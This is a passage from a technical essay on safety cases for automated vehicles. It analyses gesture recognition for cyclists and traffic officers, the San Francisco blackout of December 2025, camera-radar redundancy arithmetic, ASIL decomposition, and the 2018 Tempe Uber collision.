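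The credit for the cyclist's reaction is difficult to defend. The cyclist is facing away from the car, probably has no mirror and is steering with one hand. The two assumptions about the cyclist are also linked, because the hazardous event occurs only when the cyclist does not behave as the car's plan predicted, and the safety case then relies on the same person to react well. Cyclists who signal one thing and do another are probably more likely than average to be children, distracted or unaware of the car, so a success rate measured on average cyclists would be too high for them.

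### How often cyclists signal

Researchers in the Dutch city of Groningen followed cyclists on a bicycle fitted with a camera, without telling them. Most of the footage showed no arm signal, according to the Mindwise blog post *Do we 'know' what other cyclists are about to do*. In *Reading cyclist intentions*, Westerhuis and De Waard (2017) then tested whether people can predict a cyclist's direction without a signal. They showed 108 volunteers 24 clips of cyclists who had not signalled, stopped each clip just before the junction, and asked which way the cyclist would go. In 21 of the clips, the cyclist had three possible directions.

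| Cyclist's actual direction | Viewers who said left | Viewers who said straight on | Viewers who said right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| Straight on | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Right | 13% | 48% | 39% |

Viewers did well only with cyclists who went straight on, partly because they gave that answer more than half the time. For cyclists who turned, viewers' accuracy did not differ significantly from the one third expected from guessing. With only 15 clips of turns, the experiment could have missed a modest skill, but experienced cyclists did no better than inexperienced ones. The bottom row matters most for an ADS because it shows that viewers expected cyclists who were about to turn right to go straight on nearly half the time. A system that treats a missing signal as a sign of going straight will make the same mistake.

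A machine can measure body angles that a person would miss. In *Predicting Bicyclist Maneuvers using Explicit and Implicit Communication*, Grigoropoulos, Malcolm and colleagues (2022) recorded the arm signals, glances and posture of 31 people approaching junctions on a bicycle simulator in Munich. Their best classifier predicted the manoeuvre correctly in 67% of test cases, but there were only 37 cases. Half of the six scenarios were left turns, so always predicting "left" might have been right about 50% of the time. The data also included arm signals from the riders who gave them.

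The riders made 54 arm signals in total. If every rider completed all four scenarios that included a turn, they signaled on at most 44% of turns, even though they knew they were in a study.

The rate also depends on the place. Al-Taie, Abdrabou and colleagues (2023), in *Keep it Real*, watched 414 encounters between drivers and cyclists at five sites in Glasgow and noted whether the two interacted by gesture, head movement or a change of speed. Drivers and cyclists interacted in 25% of encounters at a junction with traffic lights, 68% at an uncontrolled junction and 83% where a cycle lane merged into traffic (only 24 encounters). Cyclists changing lanes relied mostly on arm gestures and head movements. A developer who measures signalling at one kind of junction therefore can't assume the same rate at another.

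Cyclists' own reports are consistent with this. In *Self-reported cycling behavior and previous history of traffic accidents of cyclists*, signalling violations were the most common of the five kinds of behaviour studied.

### What a raised arm means

No rider in the Munich simulator gave a wrong signal. This is the most direct evidence here that a signal predicts the turn, but it is weak. By the rule of three, 54 signals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The simulator also displayed an instruction to turn or go straight on, so the riders had no reason to change their minds, and they had nobody to wave to, so no wave could be mistaken for a signal.

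The rules for hand signals differ. American cyclists can signal a right turn by holding out the right arm or by raising a bent left arm, a gesture inherited from car drivers who could only reach the left window. A left-arm signal can therefore mean left or right, depending on the angle of the elbow. According to BikeRadar's *Stop using your left arm to signal a right turn*, 37 states told the League of American Bicyclists that they allow the right-arm version.

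People also make arm gestures that no rule book covers. At uncontrolled junctions in Glasgow, Al-Taie and colleagues saw road users wave each other through. A cyclist who waves a car on wants it to go first, but one who signals a turn may be about to cross its path. A system that confuses these gestures would be wrong about who should go first.

Cyclists' hand signals still have value. In a Rice University experiment described by road.cc, 60 drivers watched clips of a cyclist giving various cues, and arm signals were the most effective. Christine Petersen, one of the researchers, stressed signals that point in the direction of travel. An architect can reasonably treat such a signal as evidence of what the cyclist will do, but not as a commitment.

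### Recognising a cyclist's signal

*BikeActions* (Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides a public dataset for this task. The researchers rode through Munich on a bicycle with a camera and two laser scanners, and labelled 852 short sequences as walking, standing, cycling, signalling left or signalling right. The best model they tested classified 96% of held-out sequences correctly.

The conditions were favourable. The team recorded only in dry weather and daylight, often from close behind, and gave priority to people who were clearly visible and easy to track. Each sequence had to show the whole person for at least ten consecutive frames, or one second. Annotators had also marked where each action began and ended, which a car on the road has to detect without their help.

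Only 129 of the 852 sequences are signals. The held-out set contained about 130 sequences, so it would have included roughly 20 signals if the team spread the signals evenly. Even a perfect score on 20 signals is compatible with a true recognition rate of only 86%. Buettner and colleagues caution that the differences between models are very small for a set of this size.

The dataset also has local signalling rules built into it. Annotators labelled each signal by the arm the cyclist raised, and the team doubled the number of signals by mirroring them, so that a left signal became a right one. Both steps make sense in Munich. But a recogniser trained this way would probably classify the American right-turn signal, a left arm bent upwards, as a left turn, and the 96% figure does not reflect that.

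### Recognising an officer's signal

A traffic officer's gestures matter more than a cyclist's because they override lights and signs. China has eight standard officer gestures, including "stop", "slow down" and "pull over". Li, Gao and Fu (2026), in *RSC-GestureNet*, built a system that locates the officer's joints in video and gives less weight to joints it cannot locate reliably. It uses the last two seconds of movement to choose one of the eight commands or "no gesture".

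The system was correct for 93.3% of these two-second windows. The officer was giving no command in 57% of them, so a program that always output "no gesture" would have scored 57%. The system scored 91.7% on macro-F1, a fairer measure because it penalises both missed gestures and false alarms and gives all nine classes equal weight.

"Stop" had the worst result of the nine classes. The system missed about 9% of the windows in which the officer was signalling "stop", classifying nearly all of them as "no gesture". About one in five of its "stop" outputs was wrong. Li and colleagues had added a training penalty for confusing "stop" with a command to move, and they regard "no gesture" as the less dangerous error. That depends on what the vehicle does when it detects nobody directing traffic, and at a green light it drives on.

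Many of these errors occur while the officer is moving from one gesture to the next. After 98.8% of gesture changes, the system produced the correct command within about 2.7 seconds. But the test footage contains little more than two minutes of the "stop" gesture. When Li and colleagues darkened three 40-second clips to simulate poor light, macro-F1 fell to 81%.

The footage may also be less realistic than it sounds. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists only one public collection of police gestures: 21 videos of people imitating the eight Chinese commands, some of them indoors. Li and colleagues describe their videos as showing traffic officers, but they probably used this collection, because the eight gestures and the unusual square picture match. If they did, the labels start late, because the collection's creators wanted to give models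 more time to recognise each gesture. The average delay of 0.15 seconds that Li and colleagues report would then be too short, and it already excludes the time needed to find the officer's joints and plan a response.

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians* (2025) presents footage of real police officers guiding cars through junctions, filmed on drives around a town during a bike race. The released recordings have no annotations, so somebody must label them before they can serve as a test.

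### Yielding when a signal is unclear

A developer can reply that the vehicle does not need to rely on any of this, because it can use signals only as a reason for more caution. In the pothole example, the vehicle would see the right arm and keep clear of the corner, but it would not treat the space to the left as free. It would stay behind the cyclist until they had turned. With officers, it would obey anything that looks like "stop" and require much stronger evidence before accepting a command to go.

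This is a good policy for one car and one cyclist. A missing or misleading signal then costs a few seconds, and the safety case no longer needs to credit the cyclist with a last-moment swerve. (The architect must still assume how far and how fast a cyclist might move, which is the kind of limit that IEEE 2846 addresses.)

Li and colleagues measured what happens when their system withholds its least certain answers. Withholding works less well when the system gives wrong answers with high confidence.

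| Share of windows answered | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 3.2% |

Withholding a tenth of the answers halves the error rate, but about 3% of the remaining answers are still wrong. A policy of yielding when unsure does not protect against these errors.

The policy also needs a plan for cases where the system gives no answer. The car can slow down behind a cyclist. But if it waits at a junction while an officer is waving it forward, it fails to follow the officer's signal, blocks the traffic behind it, and is a hazard to following drivers, like any car that stops in its lane. The developer can let a person decide remotely, but this adds the assumption that someone will respond soon enough.

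### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo published its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed responses and sometimes added to the congestion.

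The figure of 7,000 crossings counts only successes, so it shows that the basic rule often worked but not how often it failed. Waymo says the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home, and that police and fire crews directed traffic by hand at key junctions. These actions confirm that conditions were severe, but they don't show how much of the congestion the cars caused.

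A short calculation shows how abruptly remote confirmation can fail. Let λ be the number of requests per hour, c the number of staff, and μ the number of requests that each of them can answer per hour. If λ is greater than cμ, then after t hours:

Backlog = (λ − cμ) × t

Wait for the newest request = backlog / cμ

In an invented example, ten staff who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 1,200 an hour. They keep up with 1,100 requests an hour, but at 1,800 the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and a car that makes a request after one hour waits 30 minutes. Response times from ordinary days would not show this, because the staff always had spare capacity on those days.

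Waiting cars can also block one another, as a Stanford CIS commentary reported of some robotaxis. Staff may then have to free particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. Cars stuck behind the first one may well send their own requests.

The bigger problem for a safety case is that the safeguards were not independent. The power cut turned off the traffic lights, which led to the requests. It also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and driverless cars commonly use these networks to reach remote staff. It brought officers and firefighters into the junctions, where their gestures replaced the four-way-stop rule. An outage that lasts past sunset also cuts the street lighting, and gesture recognition gets worse in poor light. A team that estimated the probability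 of each event separately and multiplied them would have concluded that the combination was extremely unlikely.

Waymo initially responded by telling its cars to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was also rolling out an update to give the whole fleet more context about regional power cuts. A car with information that the whole district has lost power has less reason to request confirmation at each junction, so the update should reduce the load on staff. If cars request fewer confirmations, the safety case depends less on how fast staff answer and more on how often the car would have been right without them. Waymo could estimate this from past requests by counting how often staff overruled the car's proposed action.

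Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require a company that handles a blackout badly to prove that it can handle an earthquake. Axios raised a similar concern about hundreds of robotaxis freezing in a disaster, when emergency crews need clear roads. A company could rehearse much of this by sending its remote staff simulated requests from an entire fleet, with every traffic light out and part of the phone network down, and measuring how long the last car waits for a response.

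## Camera and radar as backups for each other

The San Francisco power cut weakened several safeguards at once because they all depended, directly or indirectly, on the same electricity supply. Two sensors on one vehicle can likewise share a weakness. One of them can also be unavailable more often than its designers expected, as in Mohan's worked example.

In Mohan's example, the safety argument for an automated truck relies on a side camera and a radar to watch the same area redundantly, so that one can fail without loss of the function. Testing then reveals that, because of where the architect placed the camera, water spray blinds it for a hypothetical 40% of operating time in certain markets. Mohan asks whether the redundancy would still be valid, which a short calculation can answer.

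### How much the second sensor is worth

Suppose that each sensor, when it can see, misses one vehicle in 1,000 (p = 0.001), and that the truck reacts if either sensor detects something. These inputs, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. If the misses are independent, then:

P(both miss) = p²

This gives one vehicle in a million. Now let the camera be unavailable for a share u of the time, while the radar works as before:

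P(both miss) = u × p + (1 − u) × p²

With u = 0.4, the result is about 4 in 10,000, which is roughly 400 times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, because the system relies on the radar alone whenever the camera is blind.

Even this average understates how often the truck misses vehicles on a wet day. It misses one vehicle in 1,000 in spray and one in a million in dry weather, so a haulier on a rainy coast would have a far worse record than one in a desert. The team also cannot treat spray as an unusual situation, because it is present for 40% of operating time, well above the 10% at which ISO 26262 assigns the highest exposure class.

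To keep the joint figure below two in a million, the camera could be blind for no more than about 0.1% of the time, or 3.6 seconds per hour of driving. This limit on u is roughly equal to p, so the better the two sensors are, the less downtime the claim allows.

Misses can also coincide when both sensors are working, for instance because some vehicles are hard for both to detect. The correlation coefficient ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both sensors always miss the same vehicles:

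P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic use a close approximation of this formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). They call a correlation of 0.01 extremely weak and say that values this low are rare in nature. Yet it raises the probability that both sensors miss a vehicle from 1 to 11 in a million. When the camera misses a vehicle, the radar also misses it about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

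| Illustrative case | Vehicles missed by both sensors, per million |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, both sensors always available | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 11 |
| Camera blind 1% of the time | 11 |
| Camera blind 40% of the time | 401 |
| Camera blind 40% of the time, and spray raises the radar's misses to 5 in 1,000 | 2,001 |

Both results are 11 because the formulas have the same form, with u in place of ρ, but the causes are different. If spray affects only the camera, the misses remain independent, and an engineer who looks only for shared causes of failure will find nothing wrong.

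All these figures assume that the software responds when either sensor detects a vehicle. If it waits until both agree, perhaps to avoid braking for phantom obstacles, two working sensors miss about 2 vehicles in 1,000, and a truck whose camera is blind 40% of the time misses more than 40% of them. The developer therefore has to specify in the safety case how the software combines the two outputs.

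The value of p also depends on what counts as a miss. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) discusses whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames has failed, and proposes counting only failures that could lead to a safety incident. This is a sensible definition for a safety case, but it requires the team to know how late a detection can be and still be useful, which depends on speed and braking.

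### Moving the camera or adding a wiper

Mohan considers two repairs. The first is to move the camera out of the spray. The new viewpoint can affect the algorithm that classifies objects, and a longer cable can change the transient errors in the signal. The camera may also no longer cover part of the area it was supposed to share with the radar, for example beside the rear wheels. The radar would then be the only sensor there, even in dry weather. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes more generally that a vehicle can keep a perception capability overall but have too little of it in one region around the vehicle.

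Measurements from the old position do not apply to the new one, so the team has to estimate the camera's misses again and repeat the availability test in the markets where the problem appeared.

The second repair is a wiper, which needs another electronic control unit (ECU), more power and new control logic. Because the camera can back up the radar in spray only while the wiper works, the new ECU must also meet requirements with an ASIL. If the wiper cuts the time the camera is blind from 40% to 2%, the number of vehicles that both sensors miss falls from 401 to 21 per million, which is still about 20 times the rate originally claimed.

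A wiper can even create a new dependency between the camera and the radar. If the wiper shares a fuse with the radar, a seized wiper motor could blow the fuse and switch off the radar while water covers the camera. This is most likely to happen in heavy rain, when the wiper works hardest and the truck most needs the radar.

A developer can instead change what the truck does. The most drastic choice is to exclude spray from the operational design domain. Mohan mentions driving only in clear weather as one way architects make automation easier. In these markets, the truck would then stand still for 40% of its planned working time. A less drastic choice is to forbid lane changes towards the blind side, since detecting a car beside the truck matters much less if the truck stays in its lane. But the truck may then miss an exit, and it must brake for an obstacle that it could otherwise have steered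 around.

Radar can back up a camera only if the software detects that the camera is blind. Otherwise the software will treat an empty detection list as an empty road. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, observe that total failure of a camera sensor is now rather rare. Manufacturers have less control over intermittent failures, and software has difficulty identifying faults on the analogue side of the sensor while the vehicle is driving. A camera that delivers a plausible but useless picture may therefore be more dangerous than one that has failed completely.

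### When two sensors may share a requirement

The redundancy claim also determines how rigorously engineers must develop each sensor, because ASIL decomposition lets two redundant sensors share one requirement at lower levels, such as ASIL B for each instead of ASIL D. Mohan also lists a split in which one component keeps the full level and the other needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

For the truck in spray, D plus QM is the most accurate description because the radar has to do the job alone. But this split also removes the saving, and a radar from an older product line may not be able to meet level D.

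Decomposition requires the sensors to be independent and each to fulfil the original requirement alone. To establish independence, engineers following ISO 26262 must analyse common-cause failures, in which one event disables both components, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one component makes the other fail. They look for links that could lead to either kind of failure and must show that they have prevented or controlled each plausible one. For a camera and a radar, these links might include a common power supply, a computer that processes both signals, a clock that timestamps both, or a bracket that a minor collision could bend.

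Mohan's truck could easily pass this analysis, because spray that blinds only the camera is not a dependent failure. But the truck fails the second condition, because the camera cannot fulfil the requirement 40% of the time.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) reports that BMW applied the second condition strictly. The paper, by a team from BMW, two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich, describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its main example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. The system checks for the vehicle separately with radar, camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and the car brakes if at least two of the three checks produce a braking request.

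A software error in one of these channels should therefore not affect the car's reaction. Werling and colleagues still keep every channel at the original ASIL, because no channel detects every object with certainty and so none fulfils the original requirement alone. By this reasoning, Mohan's camera and radar would not qualify for lower ASILs even in dry weather.

To avoid the problem, a team could write a requirement that tolerates one miss in 1,000. Each sensor could then meet it, but the truck as a whole would be held only to that same rate. Werling and colleagues would prefer a revised standard to permit a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. This is reasonable, because under the present rule a team gets no credit for an arrangement that greatly reduces misses. However, the analysis would need agreed assumptions, and the one that would affect the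 result most is how often the sensors miss the same object.

### Mobileye's case for two separate channels

Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, makes the industry's strongest claim about independence. Many developers merge camera, radar and lidar data into a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes such sensors as complementary, because the vehicle needs all of them to build the model. Mobileye instead builds one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each must detect everything relevant and create its own model. To check this, the company tested each channel in its own fleet of development vehicles.

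The criticism of merged sensors is sound. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* likewise notes that the sensors may have overlapping fields of view without being independent. Separate channels also let the vehicle keep driving on one if the other fails.

In its safety methodology, Mobileye calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the two channels' probabilities, which assumes that their misses are independent. This would greatly reduce the testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, aim for one fatality per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. They calculate that proving this directly would take about a billion hours of driving, whereas their method would need about 100,000 hours of recorded data.

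If a camera and a radar each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a developer could demonstrate the rate for one sensor with about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure, while demonstrating the joint rate directly would take about three billion. But if failures in the same hour have a correlation of 0.01, the joint rate is about 300 times the target of one in a billion hours. The correlation would have to be around 0.00003 or lower for the joint rate to stay close to the target.

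Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once, according to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). The comparison works well for software errors but less well for weather, which can affect the camera and the radar at the same time.

### Evidence on shared errors

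Gottschalk and colleagues tested how independent the errors of neural networks are. They trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, then counted how often both were wrong about the same image. With the same training data, the correlation between their errors was between 0.71 and 0.74. With separate training data, it fell to between 0.57 and 0.66. Using different architectures barely changed the correlation.

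If misses by the truck's two sensors had a correlation of 0.6, both sensors would miss the same vehicle about 600 times in a million. One sensor alone would miss 1,000, so adding the second would prevent only 40% of the misses.

The correlation between the networks' errors was close to 1 for the images classified with the highest confidence, and between 0.23 and 0.45 for those classified with the lowest. Some of this pattern may come from mislabelled images, which make two good networks appear to fail together. If the pattern is real, though, a second network gives the least protection when the first is wrong with high confidence.

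Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to fail on different images. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Using different views of the same three-dimensional digit, a crude stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to match independent networks.

These experiments do not refute Mobileye's claim, because a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not apply directly to such sensors. The true correlation is probably well below 0.6. But True Redundancy requires a correlation thousands of times lower than 0.6, and in describing it Mobileye gives the multiplication rule but no measured correlation.

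Measuring such a low correlation is itself expensive. If the tolerable rate of joint misses is p(tol), Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even with a true correlation of zero a developer would need about this many paired observations:

N ≈ z² / p(tol)

Here z depends on the confidence required. For a target of one in a million and 95% confidence, N is roughly three million, about as many as the developer would need to test the complete system directly. N is this large because a correlation between misses shows up only when both sensors miss the same object, and the developer had hoped to avoid waiting for these rare events.

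Mohan's team already knows which conditions blind the truck's camera, so an easier test is to measure the radar in those conditions. If the radar detects 3,000 vehicles in spray without a miss, its miss rate there is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This result would cover the situation that accounts for nearly all the joint misses in the calculation, though it would not establish that the two sensors fail independently in general.

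### Rain, fog and dirt

The calculation for Mohan's truck at first assumed that spray does not harm the radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on faults in the three main types of sensor. Cameras are sensitive to glare, bad weather and sudden changes of light. Fog and rain weaken and scatter lidar's laser pulses. Radar works in darkness and most weather, but water and dust on its surface can degrade it, and reflections can produce ghost targets. Researchers have studied radar faults much less than camera or lidar faults, even though designers rely on radar in bad weather.

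Werling and colleagues note that radar algorithms, like lidar algorithms, sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background. All three sensors could therefore miss a truck that has broken down in fog. The fog hides the truck from the camera and weakens the lidar signal, and the radar may fail to distinguish the truck from the background because it isn't moving.

Rain can also cause a collision by shortening the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and making the road slippery, even when the car could tolerate either effect alone. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h might normally detect an obstacle at 50 metres and stop within 20 metres once the brakes act. It would still stop in time if only the detection distance fell to 30 metres or only the braking distance rose to 35 metres, but it would hit the obstacle if both happened. A team that models the two effects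 as independent will underestimate how often they coincide.

Even a dry radar cannot replace everything the camera does. It may detect a cyclist beside the truck, but it cannot reliably detect that the cyclist is holding out an arm. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* describes this as incomplete redundancy, in which different sensors preserve different parts of the information. It recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. The truck's claim should therefore read "detects a vehicle beside the trailer in spray", because "camera and radar cover the side" is too vague to test.

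Possenti and colleagues have published software that can help with such tests by adding simulated faults to recorded sensor data. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. A team could degrade the camera and radar recordings of the same drive together and check whether the truck's software still detects the car beside it. Earlier tools barely covered such combinations. The simulation cannot show how often spray blinds a real camera, so the team would still have to measure that on the road.

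### BMW's estimate of the remaining risk

Werling and colleagues try to quantify these uncertainties instead of using one fixed figure. They distinguish chance events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane, from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing a sensor's true miss rate. More data reduces only the lack of knowledge. Their published numbers are illustrative, so the paper explains BMW's method but does not by itself show how safe the car is.

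In a simple example, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. It would be unwise to conclude that the first sensor never fails. They therefore estimate each miss rate as:

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails to react when at least two miss:

P(no reaction) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

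The result is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as many encounters. The reduction in testing again depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for this first analysis because the sensors use different physical principles.

Voting protects against false alarms as well as misses, but a blind sensor in effect always counts as a vote against braking. If spray blinds the first sensor and the voting rule stays the same, both of the others must detect the pedestrian, and the failure rate rises to about 1 in 200, which is worse than either working sensor would achieve alone.

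In BMW's example system, monitors detect extreme weather and component failures, then either hand control to the driver or stop the car. The illustrative product definition also excludes rain. A driverless truck that has to work in wet weather has no driver to take over and can't avoid rain.

For the full analysis, the engineers no longer assume independence. They draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each factor to whatever it influences. Rain, for instance, would have arrows to both detection distance and road friction. Experts help decide which arrows to include, and the engineers estimate the strength of each influence from experiments, accident statistics and data from customers' cars. They keep even a factor with a weak effect if it affects several sensors, because it could make them fail together.

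The design of the experiments also affects which factors appear to matter. Werling and colleagues use simulated data to compare two ways of finding what shortens a sensor's detection distance. The angle of the obstructing vehicle seemed to have no effect in 100 tests that changed one factor at a time, but it had a clear effect in 96 tests that covered all combinations of four factors. The angle mattered only at higher speed, and the first series had varied it only at low speed. A team could make the same mistake with spray if it tested the side camera only at low speed, when the wheels throw up less water.

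The engineers then simulate the scenario many times, drawing different values for the uncertain factors on each run. In the example, 100,000 runs gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, compared with 0.15 for human drivers. The car's own speed contributed most to the risk. Lowering the top speed would have made the system much less useful, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

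Werling and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have little evidence early in development, so they start with assumptions from previous projects and replace them as data arrive. In their experience, the estimated risk declines steadily but occasionally rises again when better data replace an early assumption. These increases mean that some early assumptions were too optimistic, even though the engineers were looking for such assumptions.

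The simulation also helps a team decide which assumptions to check first. The team can keep a cautious assumption if it hardly affects the total risk, and collect data on the assumptions that affect the risk most. For Mohan's truck, the camera's availability would be one of the first to check.

Werling and colleagues acknowledge that how strongly rare failures depend on each other is hard to estimate, because there are so few of them to learn from. They reduce the dependence where they can, for example by training the three channels on separate datasets. This fits the finding by Gottschalk and colleagues that separate data reduced dependence more than different architectures did. But if the experts leave out an arrow because nobody thought of the connection, the simulation will treat the two factors as unrelated, and running it more times will not correct the error.

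### Emergency vehicles without a broadcast

Mohan's last example of a sensor assumption is that every emergency vehicle broadcasts its position by radio. An automated truck could instead locate a siren with several microphones, but these would be new components for a truck maker. If the assumption holds, the architect can leave them out.

The word "every" carries the whole decision. Let b be the share of emergency vehicles that broadcast, and r the share of broadcasts that the truck receives in time. A truck that depends on the radio then fails to notice this share of emergency vehicles:

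1 − b × r

With invented values of 95% for b and 99% for r, the system misses about 6% of emergency vehicles. If microphones independently detected nine out of ten of these, the share missed would fall to 0.6%. Cameras may also detect some of them by their flashing lights, but they cannot see around a corner or through the trailer.

The truck maker can test r on its own vehicles, but it has no control over b, which depends on what fire brigades, ambulance services and police forces buy and maintain. An old fire engine, an ambulance from across the border or a police car with a broken transmitter would each make the assumption false. The share may also differ by region, so the same truck design may be safe in one market and unsafe in another.

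The exceptions are also hard to find in the truck's own records. If the radio receives nothing and there are no microphones, the log of an encounter with an ambulance that isn't broadcasting may look like the log of an empty street. A few test trucks with microphones would solve this, because the developer could count the sirens they pick up without a matching broadcast. The developer would have to do this in each market where the trucks will drive, and early enough for the architect to reserve space and wiring for microphones on the production vehicle.

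## Two collisions that exposed design assumptions: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Developers can measure sirens and spray before a vehicle goes into service, but two companies learned about some of their other assumptions from collisions on public roads. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had just struck, then dragged her along the street.

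Both vehicles recorded what their software detected and did, so investigators could establish the sequence of events to a fraction of a second. It is less certain what the engineers had assumed. The reports describe design choices and sometimes the company's reasons for them, but neither company published a full safety case. Most of the assumptions therefore have to be inferred from the design, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they appeared in a written argument.

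### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about ten at night, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The central reservation had signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk, but it also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The test car, a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph.

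The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software's interpretation of what lay ahead changed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
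| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It held back emergency braking for one second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

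### Who was expected on the road

The software predicted movement partly by assigning each object a goal. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that the design made no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks.

That is the best-known assumption in the case, but it may not have been the decisive one. By NTSB's own description, the software could still predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, provided it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and observed their speed. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so it never used its rules for pedestrians to predict her path. (NTSB also attributes the misclassification itself to the missing crosswalk, without explaining how the location affected it.)

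Another rule, which did more visible damage, made the software stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed. Judging by the width of the lanes, Herzberg had crossed roughly 30 feet of road in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and a straight line through her earlier positions would have led into the car's lane. But after each reclassification, the software ignored those positions and either treated her as stationary or expected her to follow the lane. The implicit assumption was that a classification would usually stay the same long enough for the software to work out where the object was going.

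ATG could have questioned the first assumption by comparing its operator training syllabus with its software's list of goals. The training used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to look for pedestrians both on crosswalks and away from them, but the software did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the cars drove themselves, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

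The rule about earlier positions was harder to spot because it looks like a programming detail. A reviewer would have had to ask what happens to a moving object whose label keeps changing. Replaying recorded drives could then have shown how often this happened and how inaccurate the predictions became.

### The one-second delay

ATG told investigators that it had introduced the delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or find another path, and gave the operator time to take over.

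The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. After the pause, it braked up to those limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually and relied on the operator, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact speed.

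The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered about as much as the delay. If deceleration increases at a constant rate J, the speed lost after t seconds is:

Speed lost = ½ × J × t²

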